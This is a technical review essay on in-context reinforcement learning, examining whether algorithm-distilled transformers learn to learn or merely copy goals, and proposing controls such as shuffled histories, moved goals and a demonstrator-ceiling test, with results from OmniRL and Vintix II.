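This looks like an excellent learning curve, and the program counts as a learning algorithm under Kirsch and colleagues' definition, though only for an extremely narrow range of tasks. The dispute is therefore more about how general the distilled agents' procedure is, and whether it came from the source algorithm, than about whether the agents learn in context.

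Goal-copying also explains many of the other results. In Key-to-Door, an agent has to remember two positions instead of one. Walking to the key and then the door never takes more than 32 steps, and the limit is 50. The distilled model learns faster than its source because an agent that remembers the goal needs to find it only once, while gradient descent usually needs many successes to change a network's behaviour. Better episodes in the context help because they are more likely to contain a reward.

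The context-length result also fits this explanation. If the context holds only one episode, a single failure can push the last reward out of it, and the agent has to start searching again. A context of two to four episodes leaves room for some failures. But it contains very little of the source's improvement. In a training run of 2,000 episodes, four consecutive episodes cover 0.2% of the run, and the source will hardly change over them. The model may instead infer from its context how competent the source was at that point and act at about the same level, as the critic suggested. That would add some gradual improvement to the basic rule.

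### Why expert distillation does not settle the matter

If goal-copying is easy, one might expect the expert-distilled model to learn it too, because it was also trained on many tasks with different goals, and its context covered several episodes of each task.

Expert data contain almost no failures. An expert goes straight to the goal and gets a reward in every episode, so the data don't show the transformer what to do without one. Using the rewards doesn't help it predict actions either, because it can copy where the expert went in the previous episode. In the test, it starts without an expert's episodes to copy. It may then keep going to one goal position from its training data, whether or not it gets a reward. Laskin and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model could not explore because its training data contained no exploration.

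Expert distillation therefore removes both the agent's improvement and its searching from the histories. Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to the missing improvement, but the missing search could explain it on its own.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, ran an experiment that comes close to separating them, although their purpose was to compare training objectives. They divided each learning history into thirds and trained a separate algorithm-distillation model on each part. In the last third of their 9-by-9 Key-to-Door data, the source agents already succeeded in 98% of episodes, so there was little improvement left to imitate. With five histories for each of 1,000 tasks, the model trained on this part still scored 0.82 on new tasks, compared with 0.93 for a model trained on the full histories. (The score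 averages performance over 100 test episodes, and 1 is the level of an expert.)

An agent with no memory between episodes could not have scored 0.82. It can visit at most 50 of the 80 other squares in an episode, so it would miss the key in more than a third of tasks. The model must have been using its earlier episodes, although it had trained on agents that were nearly expert from start to finish. Those agents still failed occasionally, and their algorithm mixed in some random actions, which may have been enough to teach the model how to search. When the data was cut to one history per task, the model scored 0.48 after training on the last third, compared with 0.77 after training on full histories. Training data that shows agents improving may therefore help, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

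### Evidence that goal-copying does not explain

The bandit results are the best evidence for Laskin and colleagues' interpretation. When the better machines switched from the odd-numbered ones to the even-numbered ones, the distilled model did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation failed to adapt.

Laskin and colleagues describe the even-machine tasks as out of distribution, but they were only rare, since even machines were the better ones in about 5% of cases during training. An agent that had learned these frequencies would start out favouring odd machines by 19 to 1 and would need a lot of evidence to overcome that bias. RL² was trained to maximise reward under those frequencies, so learning the bias would have raised its training reward. UCB has no such bias, because it treats all machines alike until it has tried them. A model that imitates UCB's choices should therefore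 explore the even machines too, as the distilled model appears to have done.

This is hard to explain as returning to the last reward. If machines pay out only some of the time, an agent that sticks with the first one to pay will often settle on a poor machine. The model seems to have copied at least part of how its source explores. It could still have learned something cruder than UCB, such as trying every machine a few times and then keeping the one that has paid most. A hand-written agent that followed this rule would be a useful baseline, because a model that had learned only that rule should do no better.

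Others have answered the critic by pointing to Watermaze, which is much richer than a dark grid. Its goals can be anywhere in a continuous space, so a model can't store a complete list of them. The agent also gets images instead of coordinates, and has to recognise a place from the coloured patterns on the walls. The critic replied that the same rule still works because the platform doesn't move between episodes. That seems right. Finding the way back from images is harder than walking to known coordinates, but the model could have learned this skill in training and reused it for every platform, so it would only need to learn the platform's location from the context.

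Another reply is that the heuristic and some real distillation could both be present, which is consistent with the published results. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would have to change the histories, rewards or task in ways that affect only one of them.

### Histories without order, and without a learner

The most direct test of the policy-improvement explanation is to shuffle the order of the episodes. Shuffled histories contain the same failures, successes and goals, but no longer show an agent getting better. A transformer that learned to continue a trend should therefore stop improving, while one that learned to copy goals should do about as well as before, since a rewarded episode reveals the goal wherever it appears in the context.

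Tarasov and colleagues trained models on shuffled histories from a 19-by-19 Dark Room and a 13-by-13 Key-to-Door. They compared algorithm distillation with models that used the same kind of transformer but learned to estimate the future reward of each action. On average, the models trained to estimate rewards did better on the shuffled data, so they could learn to adapt in context without seeing episodes in order of improvement. But their training objective distinguished good actions from bad ones, whereas algorithm distillation only imitates the actions in its data. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether the order matters to algorithm distillation.

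The larger Dark Room was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of shuffling. In this version, an episode lasts up to 100 steps and ends when the agent finds the goal. An agent that remembers nothing and follows the same path every time can pass 100 of the other 360 squares, and so find 28% of the goals. With ordered histories, one for each goal, algorithm distillation scored between 0.16 and 0.26, so the model had barely acquired the ability that shuffling was supposed to remove. Key-to-Door was more promising, because the model scored 0.60 there with 1,000 training tasks. But Tarasov and colleagues had thinned the ordered histories and not the shuffled ones, so the two conditions differed in more than order.

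In *ReLIC* (2024), shuffling did no harm to an agent trained by reinforcement learning to find things in simulated homes over a long series of episodes. Its success rate was 3% lower when the episodes in its context kept their original order during training than when they were shuffled. The researchers suggest that shuffling helps by making the contexts more varied. Because this agent had rewards to train on, the result can't show how shuffling would affect an agent trained by imitation.

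Some researchers have in effect run the opposite control, keeping the improvement but removing the learner. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) describes making histories for image-based environments from an oracle, an agent that already knows how to do the task. The researchers add random errors to its actions and gradually reduce them, so that it appears to improve. Moeini and colleagues describe a similar method that starts from an imperfect policy. The method originated in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, which reports that in-context reinforcement learning can emerge from such histories. The purpose was practical, because adding noise to a finished agent is faster than training a new one for every task.

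The noisy agent that generates these artificial histories never learns or uses rewards to choose its actions. So if a transformer trained on its episodes can find new goals by trial and error, it can't have copied that ability from a learning algorithm. It must have learned its own rule for predicting the data, and returning to rewarded places is an obvious candidate. Models trained on real learning histories may not do the same, but improvement in a new task isn't enough to show that they have distilled the algorithm that produced those histories.

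### Changing the rewards

A second missing control is to permute the rewards across episodes, so that the context contains the same rewards but they no longer mark the goal. This would test whether the agent uses the rewards at all. It can't separate goal-copying from more general learning, because both depend on rewards and should fail when the rewards are permuted.

Researchers could run a more revealing version by planting a false reward at test time. After an agent in Dark Room has failed to find the goal, they could edit its context to show a reward at a square it passed. If the goal-copying explanation is right, the agent will walk to that square in the next episode. How long it keeps returning there without success would show how it weighs one old reward against repeated failures.

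Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a reward control on language models in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They gave a model its earlier attempts at a programming problem or a text game based on school science, each with a score, and asked it to try again. They reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones, or left them out. In all three conditions, a model with 9 billion parameters improved almost as much as it did with the true scores. Even with reversed scores, it did much better than with no earlier attempts. Min and colleagues found a similar result when they randomly labeled the examples in a prompt.

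The scores had a small effect in the expected direction. When Kwon and colleagues added the true scores, the model reproduced its best attempt more often (3.0% of the time instead of 1.8%) and its worst less often (2.5% instead of 3.1%). Position had a larger effect. When the best attempt was moved to the end of the prompt, the model reproduced it 13.2% of the time, up from 3.0%.

Another of their measures is less informative. Earlier attempts with true scores improved performance in 147 of 360 pairings of six models with programming problems. True scores beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those 147. If the scores made no difference and there were no ties, true scores would come first by chance in about a third of the cases, or about 49. Ties must have been common, and Kwon and colleagues counted them as evidence that the scores didn't matter.

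The conclusion that these language models imitate their earlier attempts more than they learn from rewards doesn't carry over to algorithm distillation, and the paper explicitly excludes models trained for in-context reinforcement learning. A language model can already program and can partly judge an attempt by reading it, so it often doesn't need the score. In a dark grid, however, only the reward distinguishes the goal from the other squares.

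### Moving the goal

The last missing control is to move the goal partway through the test. In every navigation environment Laskin and colleagues tested, the goal stayed in the same place throughout each task, so the location of an earlier reward was never misleading.

If the goal moved, an agent that always returned to its last reward, with a context of four episodes, would keep going to the old square for about four episodes, until the old reward dropped out of its context and it started searching again. Recovery alone would be weak evidence that the agent had learned from its failures, since it could come from forgetting. An agent that did learn from them should give up on the old square after one or two visits. A slightly better heuristic, which starts searching whenever the last episode brought no reward, would also recover quickly, so this test too would need a hand-written agent for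 comparison.

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) reviewed the field with such changes in mind. They argue that success on held-out tasks doesn't show whether an agent can recover from a change or disregard outdated evidence. They recommend reporting how performance recovers after a change, and say the field still lacks a shared standard for doing so.

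Tarasov and colleagues ran a related test in which the effects of the agent's actions changed while the goal stayed the same. They collected histories in two versions of the 19-by-19 Dark Room. In one, for instance, the directions could be reversed. They then put the trained agents in a room where one half used the first version and the other half used the second. An agent that crosses the middle has to notice that its actions now have different effects, so remembering the goal isn't enough.

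Algorithm distillation did poorly even in the ordinary rooms, where its average score was about 0.20, and its score fell to 0.07 in the mixed room. The clearest result came from one of the models trained to estimate rewards. With the most training data, it scored 0.86 in each of the ordinary rooms, but in the mixed room it scored 0.77 for goals in one half and 0.09 for goals in the other. It could identify its set of controls when they stayed the same, but mostly failed when it had to switch between sets within an episode.

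## Cutting the demonstrations short: can an imitator pass its teacher?

An imitator that has learned how its teacher improves could keep improving past the teacher's best level, while one that has only learned what the teacher does would have nothing left to copy. Algorithm distillation experiments can rarely distinguish between the two, because the teachers have usually finished learning. Laskin and colleagues, for instance, describe training each source agent until it converges to the optimal policy, which an imitator cannot outperform. Researchers could instead cut the learning histories short, train an imitator on them, and check whether its improvement stops where the data stop.

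### Three ways of beating a teacher

The claim that an imitator is "better than the demonstrator" can mean three things. The imitator may reach the same level in fewer episodes. It may score higher than its demonstrators do on average, by avoiding some of their mistakes. Or it may get a higher return (total reward in an episode) than any episode in its training data.

Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned faster than its source, but the source reached slightly higher final performance. The friend in the video game example also learned faster than the player, but may not have played any better than the player did in the winning attempt.

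The transformer also became nearly optimal when its context came from a half-trained agent. This suggests more than a gain in speed, although its training data included agents that had mastered other goals in the same room. Under the definition in Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), a reinforcement-learning algorithm must produce a policy with a higher expected return than the experience it was given, and this return should tend to rise with more experience. A transformer could meet that definition by recalling how good agents behaved late in their training, so researchers have to cut the training data short as well as the context to rule this out.

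### The demonstrator-ceiling test

The demonstrator-ceiling test checks whether an imitator exceeds the best performance present anywhere in its training data. Critics of algorithm distillation have proposed a simple version that needs only one environment:

1. Train a teacher with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and save its learning history, but stop saving well before it converges.
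2. Train the imitator on the saved part only.
3. Run the imitator in the same environment with fixed weights, for many more episodes than the saved history contains.
4. Let the teacher continue its own training, and keep the results from the imitator.
5. Compare the imitator's later returns with the best return in the saved history, and with the teacher's later returns.

This test is fairly easy because the imitator doesn't have to transfer anything to an unfamiliar environment. The teacher's later returns show how much was left to learn.

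The result can be expressed as the excess over the ceiling,

E = R − C,

where R is the imitator's average return late in the test and C is the best return in the saved history.

C can reasonably be either the teacher's best average over, say, 50 consecutive episodes, which measures how good it had become, or its best single episode, which is a stricter standard because it includes the teacher's luck. Reporting both makes sense. If there are several tasks, the researchers should calculate E for each task and then average the results, because some tasks allow higher returns than others. In Dark Room, an agent can collect 20 rewards from a goal next to the starting square but only 13 from a goal eight steps away.

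In this invented example, a game has a maximum score of 100. The researchers stop saving the history at episode 1,000, when the teacher averages 40. The teacher's last 50 episodes vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5, so the best of them scores about 51. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Average score (invented) | Teacher left running | Imitator: plateau | Imitator: faster plateau | Imitator: continued rise |
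|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around episode 100 | 6 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| Around episode 500 | 24 | 23 | 40 | 29 |
| Around episode 1,000 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 45 |
| Around episode 2,000 | 61 | 40 | 41 | 63 |
| Around episode 5,000 | 88 | 40 | 41 | 85 |
| Final excess over best average (40) | | 0 | +1 | +45 |
| Final excess over best episode (51) | | −11 | −10 | +34 |

The test has to run for much longer than the saved history because, at episode 1,000, the imitator that keeps rising is still below the teacher's best saved episode. If the test ended at episode 500, the imitator with the faster plateau would look the most impressive, leading the teacher by 40 to 24, even though it has only reached the end of the saved history sooner.

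A plateau would not prove that imitators can't learn to improve. The network might be too small, or its context too short to contain any visible improvement. To check, the researchers could train the same network on the teacher's full history. If the network still stopped at 40, the early cut-off would not be the reason for the plateau.

The cut-off could also train the imitator to stop improving. If every history ends at about the same level, "improve up to 40 and stay there" fits the data as well as "keep improving". A better design would use many histories that end at different levels and treat the highest of those levels as the ceiling. Even then, the training loss doesn't constrain what the imitator does beyond the ceiling. Whether it keeps improving depends on which rule it learned, and on whether a network with fixed weights can perform enough serial computation to imitate a long run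 of weight updates.

### Passing the ceiling without learning to improve

An imitator must exceed the best performance in its shortened demonstrations to show that it can improve on its teacher, but even then it may have done so in a simpler way than by learning to learn.

The simplest way for an imitator to pass its teacher is to leave out the teacher's random mistakes. Suppose a game has 100 separate choices between two moves, and each right move scores a point. The demonstrators pick the right move 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They average 70 points, and the best of 1,000 games will score about 85. An imitator that always makes the demonstrators' most common move will score 100. It beats their best game by about 15 points, although it has learned nothing about how to get better at the game.

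The way an imitator turns its predictions into actions determines how much of this noise it removes. Many models have a temperature setting T, which changes a predicted probability p into one proportional to p^(1/T). At a temperature of 1, an accurate imitator makes mistakes as often as its demonstrators do, and scores 70. At 0.5 it picks the right move about 84% of the time, and at 0.25 about 97%. At temperatures near zero, it almost always makes the demonstrators' most common move.

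Two controls can test whether the imitator succeeds only by removing the demonstrators' mistakes. Researchers can run the imitator at a temperature of 1, and they can score a majority-vote policy, which always takes the action that the demonstrators took most often in the same situation. If the imitator scores no higher than the majority vote, removing mistakes is enough to explain its success. Both controls are more informative if the demonstrators share some of their mistakes. Where 60% of them make the same wrong move, for example, the majority vote will be wrong too. Half-trained agents probably share many mistakes, so histories that stop early should suit this test.

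An imitator can also pass the ceiling by joining good fragments from different episodes. In Key-to-Door, the agent might take 6 steps to reach the key and 30 more to find the door in one recorded episode, and 25 steps to the key and 8 to the door in another. The shorter episode takes 33 steps. An imitator that combined the quick routes to the key and the door would need only 14, if the routes connect.

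The control is a best-fragment policy, which follows the best route through the recorded moves in a task. Researchers can calculate this route from a map of every recorded move, the position it led to and the reward it earned. An imitator would have to beat this route to show that it had done more than recombine its data.

Copying a goal can have the same effect. If the histories from Dark Room stop while the teachers average 8 rewards per episode, the simple search-and-return program from the previous section will double the teachers' score. That program, or a similar one, should be a baseline.

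In the most convincing environments, better play would require actions that are absent from the data. For example, suppose each task is a lock with its own ten-digit code. An episode ends at the first wrong digit, and the score is the number of correct digits before it. The teacher finds the code by trial and error, and its history stops as soon as it has found the fifth digit. No recorded episode for that lock contains the sixth digit, so an imitator can't get it by removing mistakes, joining fragments or returning to an old reward. If it repeats the five known digits and then guesses, its average score will be about 5.1.

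An imitator that has learned to try new digits and keep the ones that work could find the whole code. If it never repeated a failed guess, it would need about 24 episodes on average to find the remaining five digits. It would have acquired a learning procedure by watching an agent learn, though a narrow one that a short hand-written program could also carry out.

The environments researchers commonly use are poorly suited to the strict version of the test. In three of the four navigation environments Laskin and colleagues used, a single successful episode earns the maximum return, so once the teacher succeeds, even by luck, an imitator can't beat its best episode. A score that also counted the number of steps would leave more room for improvement.

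### Learning from noise instead of a learner

The closest published experiments use the artificial histories described in the previous section, where a fixed policy appears to improve because its random errors become rarer. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, the policy takes a random action with probability ε, which starts at 1 and falls slightly with every action.

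When ε fell to zero, the last tenth of each history was free of noise. Transformers trained on these histories learned to find new goals in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze. They could not have outperformed their training data in the grid environments, because that data included perfect play.

The researchers then stopped ε from reaching zero, which is similar to cutting a learning history short. As a result, even the best policy in the data made many mistakes, but the imitators did much better than that policy on new tasks.

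| Average return | Best policy in the data | Imitator | Approximate optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 | 16 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 | 2 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 | 1 |

The paper describes this as outperforming the best policy in the data, which is correct if "best" refers to the average return at the lowest level of noise. The imitators succeeded more consistently than their demonstrator, but they did no better than its successful episodes. In Watermaze, a policy that averages 0.52 finds the platform in about half of its episodes and scores the maximum of 1 in each of those. In Key-to-Door, the noisy policy rarely reached the door with the key, but it scored the maximum of 2 when it did.

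Removing mistakes could account for much of this. Dark Room has five possible actions. A demonstrator that acts randomly half the time still takes its intended action 60% of the time (50% on purpose and 10% by chance) and each of the others 10% of the time. The intended action is the most common one at any noise level below 100%. So an imitator that works out where the goal is and takes the most common action for that goal will behave like the original noise-free policy.

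Alternatively, the imitators may have continued the trend. The noise fell throughout each history, so a model might have learned to act with a little less noise than its context contained, and continued until its noise was below the lowest level in the data. That would be closer to what algorithm distillation is supposed to do, although the only improvement would be fewer random moves. Running the imitators at a temperature of 1 would help to separate the explanations. If their scores in Dark Room fell to around 6, their way of choosing actions had removed the noise. If the scores stayed near 14, the models themselves must have predicted less noise than the training data contained.

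Another experiment in the paper partly supports the trend explanation. The researchers changed how quickly the noise fell in Key-to-Door, while keeping the final noise level and the total amount of data the same. The imitators did best when each history lasted 2,000 episodes, and worse with 200, 4,000 or 10,000. If they had only averaged out mistakes, the pace should have mattered less. The researchers suggest that slow changes are hard to detect within a limited context, which fits a model that follows the trend. But they also suggest fast schedules contain too little exploration, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the trend.

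A third experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers made the demonstrator in Key-to-Door worse, reducing its average return from 1.0 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. At 0.6, the imitator still beat the demonstrator but struggled to learn to find the door. At 0.3, it learned to collect the key but not to find the door. The researchers think the data must contain enough examples of every subgoal. An agent that had learned to search by trial and error could have applied the same skill to the door after finding the key. These imitators seem to have needed many examples of each part of the task, as they would if they were cleaning up and combining behaviour they had already seen.

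### Better labels and better weights

Some methods learn from poor data without relying on imitation to improve it. Lee and colleagues' model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict the optimal action a* in a state s from a dataset D of past interactions in the same task. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, give its training loss, which is the average over all training examples of

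−log P_θ(a* | s, D).

The interactions in D can be completely random. In Dark Room, for instance, D might record an agent wandering and stumbling on the goal once, and a* would be the next step towards that goal. After training, the model could do far better than the agent in D without passing its teacher, because its teacher is the optimal policy that supplied a*, which no model can outperform.

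The model can still be a good learner. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training it this way produces posterior sampling. This method tracks how probable each possible task is, draws one at random according to those probabilities, acts as if it were the real task, and updates the probabilities with what it observes. This is a sensible way to explore, and it improves with experience. But none of this is evidence about imitators that have seen only mediocre play.

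Optimal labels don't guarantee success either. Dong and colleagues tested a version of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer in Miniworld, where an agent sees small images of a room and has to reach the correct box out of four coloured ones. They gave it optimal labels only for states that appeared in the recorded data. They expected it to perform at least as well as their own method, but when it had to collect its own experience, it did poorly, while their method gradually improved.

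Their method, the Decision Importance Transformer, has no optimal labels. It imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to the ones that turned out well. For each action a in state s, it estimates the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more future reward that action brings than the demonstrator's average behaviour in the same state. It then multiplies the action's term in the imitation loss by

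exp(A(s, a)/η),

where a smaller η makes the weighting stronger.

This weighting can correct mistakes that most of the demonstrators share. Suppose 40% of them choose the right action, which earns a reward of 1, and 60% choose the wrong one, which earns 0. The average reward is 0.4, so the advantages are +0.6 and −0.4. With η = 1, which Dong and colleagues used throughout, a model trained on the weighted data would choose the right action 64% of the time. With η = 0.25, it would choose the right action 97% of the time. Plain imitation would stay at 40%, and a majority vote would always choose the wrong action.

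In a 10-by-10 Dark Room, Dong and colleagues mixed optimal and random actions so that the data's average return was below 30% of the optimum. They trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. Plain imitation did poorly over 40 test episodes, while the weighted model kept improving and overtook both algorithm distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

The failure of plain imitation seems to conflict with the noise distillation results, where imitators did well with similarly noisy data. The noise in Dong and colleagues' data stayed constant, while in the noise distillation histories it fell over time. This may be another sign that the trend matters, but the studies also used different rooms, contexts and test lengths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

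The weighted model's success doesn't show that an imitator can outperform its teacher. First, the model improves because its training objective uses rewards, which algorithm distillation's doesn't. Second, Dong and colleagues included optimal actions in the Dark Room and Miniworld data so that the model could infer an optimal policy. For two robot control tasks, they sampled the data from the histories of agents trained to convergence. They say that near-optimal play is very unlikely to emerge from random behaviour without any information about optimal policies.

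### The dispute over accelerated PPO

The clearest disagreement about whether an imitator can outperform its teacher concerns an experiment with real learning histories. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to imitate agents that were learning by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a policy in small, limited steps. They call the resulting models generally learning agents. They also tested whether these agents could learn in unfamiliar environments, which is a separate question from whether they can outperform PPO in the environments they were trained on.

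Kirsch and colleagues included only some stages of PPO's progress in the transformer's context. With a "gap" of 3, they kept the original policy, the policy after three updates, the policy after six, and so on. Each policy in the context was therefore noticeably better than the one before, so imitating the sequence should produce larger improvements. This resembles Laskin and colleagues' use of every tenth episode, but it skips policy updates instead of episodes.

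Kirsch writes in his thesis that the aim was to exceed the performance of the algorithm that generated the data, not just copy it. His results from a small 3-by-3 grid support only the claim that the transformer learns faster than that algorithm, PPO. Larger gaps made the transformer learn faster, and with a gap of 8 it was close to optimal while PPO was still performing poorly. But PPO has to train for about eight times as long to produce the same number of steps with a gap of 8, so the training data included much better play than PPO had reached at the same point on the graph.

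Kirsch also tried the largest possible gap, in which the transformer always had to predict the actions of the best policy in the data. It learned that policy. Because there was only one task, it could store the solution and didn't need to learn during the test. Increasing the gap therefore moves the transformer gradually from imitating a learner to imitating an expert, but its performance is still limited by the best policy in the data.

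The dispute was about a second graph, for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The transformer's return rose steeply over about 30 episodes, far above a nearly flat line. In an online discussion, a defender of the paper took the flat line to be the PPO teacher's return and concluded that the transformer had surpassed its teacher. A critic replied that a model can't learn to improve by imitating an agent that isn't improving, and suspected that PPO had continued for many more episodes than the graph showed and that the transformer had trained on those too. The defender then agreed that they had misread the graph, and that it didn't show whether the transformer had beaten the best performance in its training data.

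Kirsch's thesis includes what appears to be the same graph, and its legend labels the flat line as a random policy. If it is the same graph, the line doesn't show the teacher's performance, and rising above it shows only that the transformer did better than chance. It did so even in its first episodes, which Kirsch takes as a sign that the transformer had stored some knowledge of the task.

The thesis has a longer, more informative comparison. In four robot control environments, including Ant, the transformer tended to learn from less experience than PPO but levelled off at a much lower return. It had trained on Ant data in which random transformations scrambled the observations and actions, which is harder than copying PPO on the ordinary robot. Kirsch expects more varied training, larger models and longer contexts to help. The pattern so far resembles the faster plateau in the invented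 example, but the PPO histories were not cut short, so the experiment doesn't show whether an imitator can pass the point where its demonstrations stop. In a 2023 talk, Kirsch summarised the work similarly: "We distill an accelerated PPO into a Transformer."

The critic also found it suspicious that the paper didn't include the demonstrator-ceiling test, which would have been easy to run on a single environment. The omission is weak evidence that the imitator would have failed, since researchers who had seen it pass the ceiling would probably have said so prominently. But if they only wanted to build a good agent, they had no reason to run a test that required discarding the best part of their data.

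### Real histories that stop early

No published study appears to have run the full test on histories from a real learning algorithm. Tarasov and colleagues came close by training one of their imitators on only the first third of each learning history. But in their version of Key-to-Door, one lucky success already earns the maximum return, so no imitator could have exceeded the best episode.

In an informal experiment on a much simpler task, a bandit problem, someone also trained a recurrent network to imitate the first 50 steps of UCB and reported that it continued to learn successfully up to step 100. This suggests that an imitator can keep applying a rule for longer than its demonstrations lasted. UCB is a favourable case, because it uses the same short formula at every step and tracks only how often it has tried each machine and what that machine has paid. PPO stores what it has learned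 in thousands of network weights or more, and an imitator would have to reproduce the effect of changing those weights without changing its own weights.

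## Agents tested in environments they were not trained on

An agent trained directly on reward has no teacher to outperform, so the demonstrator-ceiling test doesn't apply to it. In practice, the test doesn't apply to agents that imitate optimal actions either, because optimal actions can't be outperformed. Evidence that either kind of agent has learned to learn has to come from testing it in unfamiliar environments and checking whether its score rises between its first attempt and later ones.

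Early agents faced an easy version of this test. RL² (2016) learned across the episodes of each task, but its bandit experiments tested it only on new slot machines whose payout rates came from the same range as in training. Moeini and colleagues write in their survey that agents of this generation did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. One hypothesis they mention is task identification, in which the agent treats a new task as if it were a similar one from its training. They say later agents generalise further, but the reason is still an open problem.

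### Randomly generated decision problems

Generating tasks at random can stop an agent from relying on similar tasks. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents AnyMDP, a collection of tasks that each have numbered states, five actions and their own random rules for movement and reward. The agent sees only the number of its current state. Purely random rules tend to produce easy problems, so AnyMDP puts the states in an order and lets each action move the agent only a short way along it. The most valuable states are at the far end, which an agent acting at random rarely reaches.

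Wang and colleagues trained their agent, OmniRL, on 512,000 sequences of 12,000 steps each, from tasks with 16 to 128 states. Policies of varying quality chose the actions in these sequences, while the network learned to predict the optimal action at each step. They tested OmniRL on new generated tasks and on several well-known small games it had not trained on. In the table, 0% is random play and 100% is optimal play. The number in brackets is how many steps each method needed to come within about 1% of its own best score.

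| Test task | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, 16 states | 92.0% (297,000) | 90.6% (476,000) | 95.3% (2,000) |
| Generated, 128 states | 73.2% (1.8 million) | 49.0% (1.3 million) | 80.2% (36,300) |
| Cliff Walking | 100% (3,100) | 95.9% (99,300) | 100% (3,000) |
| Frozen Lake, slippery | 96.0% (208,000) | 95.6% (73,600) | 79.5% (7,700) |
| Pendulum, Earth gravity | 90.2% (2.0 million) | 98.3% (186,000) | 73.4% (33,000) |
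| Dark Room, 10 by 10 | 89.0% (31,100) | 92.3% (15,700) | 91.7% (2,800) |

OmniRL's results are good evidence of a learning procedure that works across quite different small problems. The Dark Room result is stronger evidence than it was for algorithm distillation, because OmniRL had never trained on a dark grid. If it returns to rewarded squares, it learned to do so from tasks that were not grids. The choice of training tasks also mattered. The same network trained on Garnet tasks, an older kind of random problem, scored 47.8% on the 16-state tasks and 0% on the pendulum.

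Wang and colleagues' conference slides describe OmniRL as two orders of magnitude more sample-efficient than standard reinforcement learning. That is about right for the 16-state tasks, but Q-learning was just as fast on Cliff Walking, and PPO needed less than six times as many steps in Dark Room. Comparing step counts also favors methods that stop improving early. The Garnet-trained network looks faster than OmniRL because it needed only 1,600 steps to reach its 47.8%. Giving every method the same number of steps and comparing their scores would avoid this problem. The researchers helped the baselines by tuning Q-learning and PPO separately for the test problems, but they also helped OmniRL by adjusting the rewards, which they found it needed to work well.

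Wang and colleagues then asked how many training tasks an agent needs. They trained four networks on 128,000 sequences each, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 different 16-state tasks. For each network they measured

d = 1 − L_t/L₀,

where L₀ is the error in predicting optimal actions at the start of a task and L_t is the error after t steps. A d of 80% means that experience of the task has removed four-fifths of the original error.

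| Number of training tasks | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest d on training tasks | over 81.0% | over 65.4% | at least 86.6% | at least 84.5% |
| Highest d on new tasks | 17.9% | 38.0% | 84.4% | at least 84.8% |
| Steps to reach 80%, training tasks | 880 | not reached | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| Steps to reach 80%, new tasks | not reached | not reached | 3,900 | 5,100 |

With 100 training tasks, the network adapted quickly to tasks it had trained on and hardly at all to new ones, as task identification predicts. With 10,000, it could learn new tasks but was still faster on familiar ones. With 128,000, it learned both equally fast. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift from task identification to task learning, and their results support that description. In networks trained on 10,000 tasks or fewer, longer training eventually worsened performance on new tasks,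 much like the transient generalisation that Singh and colleagues saw with handwritten characters.

The more general network was also slower on its own training tasks, needing 5,200 steps compared with 880 for the narrowest network. A short test on familiar tasks would therefore favour the narrowest network, even though it had learned the least about how to learn. Wang and colleagues recommend judging agents by their performance after a long time in a task. Their generated tasks would also allow a stricter control, since the exact rules of every training task are known. Researchers could calculate the choices of an agent that assumes every task is one of the training tasks, as Raventós and colleagues did for regression, and compare the trained network's choices with them.

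Training on many tasks may not be enough for agents to handle new ones. In *XLand-100b*, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) released learning histories from nearly 30,000 tasks and found that common in-context reinforcement-learning methods still performed poorly on new and varied tasks.

### Held-out tasks in ten domains

OmniRL's problems have few enough states that each one can be numbered. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) worked with continuous control instead. They trained one 928-million-parameter model on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot arms, robot hands, driving and heating buildings, and held out 46 other tasks from the same domains. Like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the model learned to predict a demonstrator's actions.

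In one test of Vintix II, the researchers filled the model's context with 2,500 steps of a demonstrator performing the held-out task. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the demonstrator 100%, the model scored 102% in driving, 100% and 92% in two control domains, and 78% in managing the energy use of buildings. The researchers also compared it with their earlier model, *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025), which was trained by algorithm distillation. Vintix II scored 63 percentage points higher on unseen robot-arm tasks, 17 higher on robot hands and 4 higher on simulated bodies with altered physics. But it also had about three times as much training data and generated actions differently, so the gain can't be attributed to the change in training method alone.

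These scores also don't show how much the model learned during the test. In another test, the model began each held-out task with an empty context, and in eight of the ten domains it did about as well as it had with demonstrations. Polubarov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can adapt on its own, but an agent that played well from its first step and ignored its context would produce the same result. Increasing the demonstrations from 500 steps to 4,000 raised scores in three domains and made little difference in the other seven.

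The main results show episode-by-episode curves only for the training tasks. The curves rise in most domains, but in four they start close to the demonstrator's level. The model did best on held-out tasks in two of those four, driving and one of the control domains. Zero-shot generalisation from skills the model already had could explain much of its success there. Curves for the held-out tasks would help to settle this.

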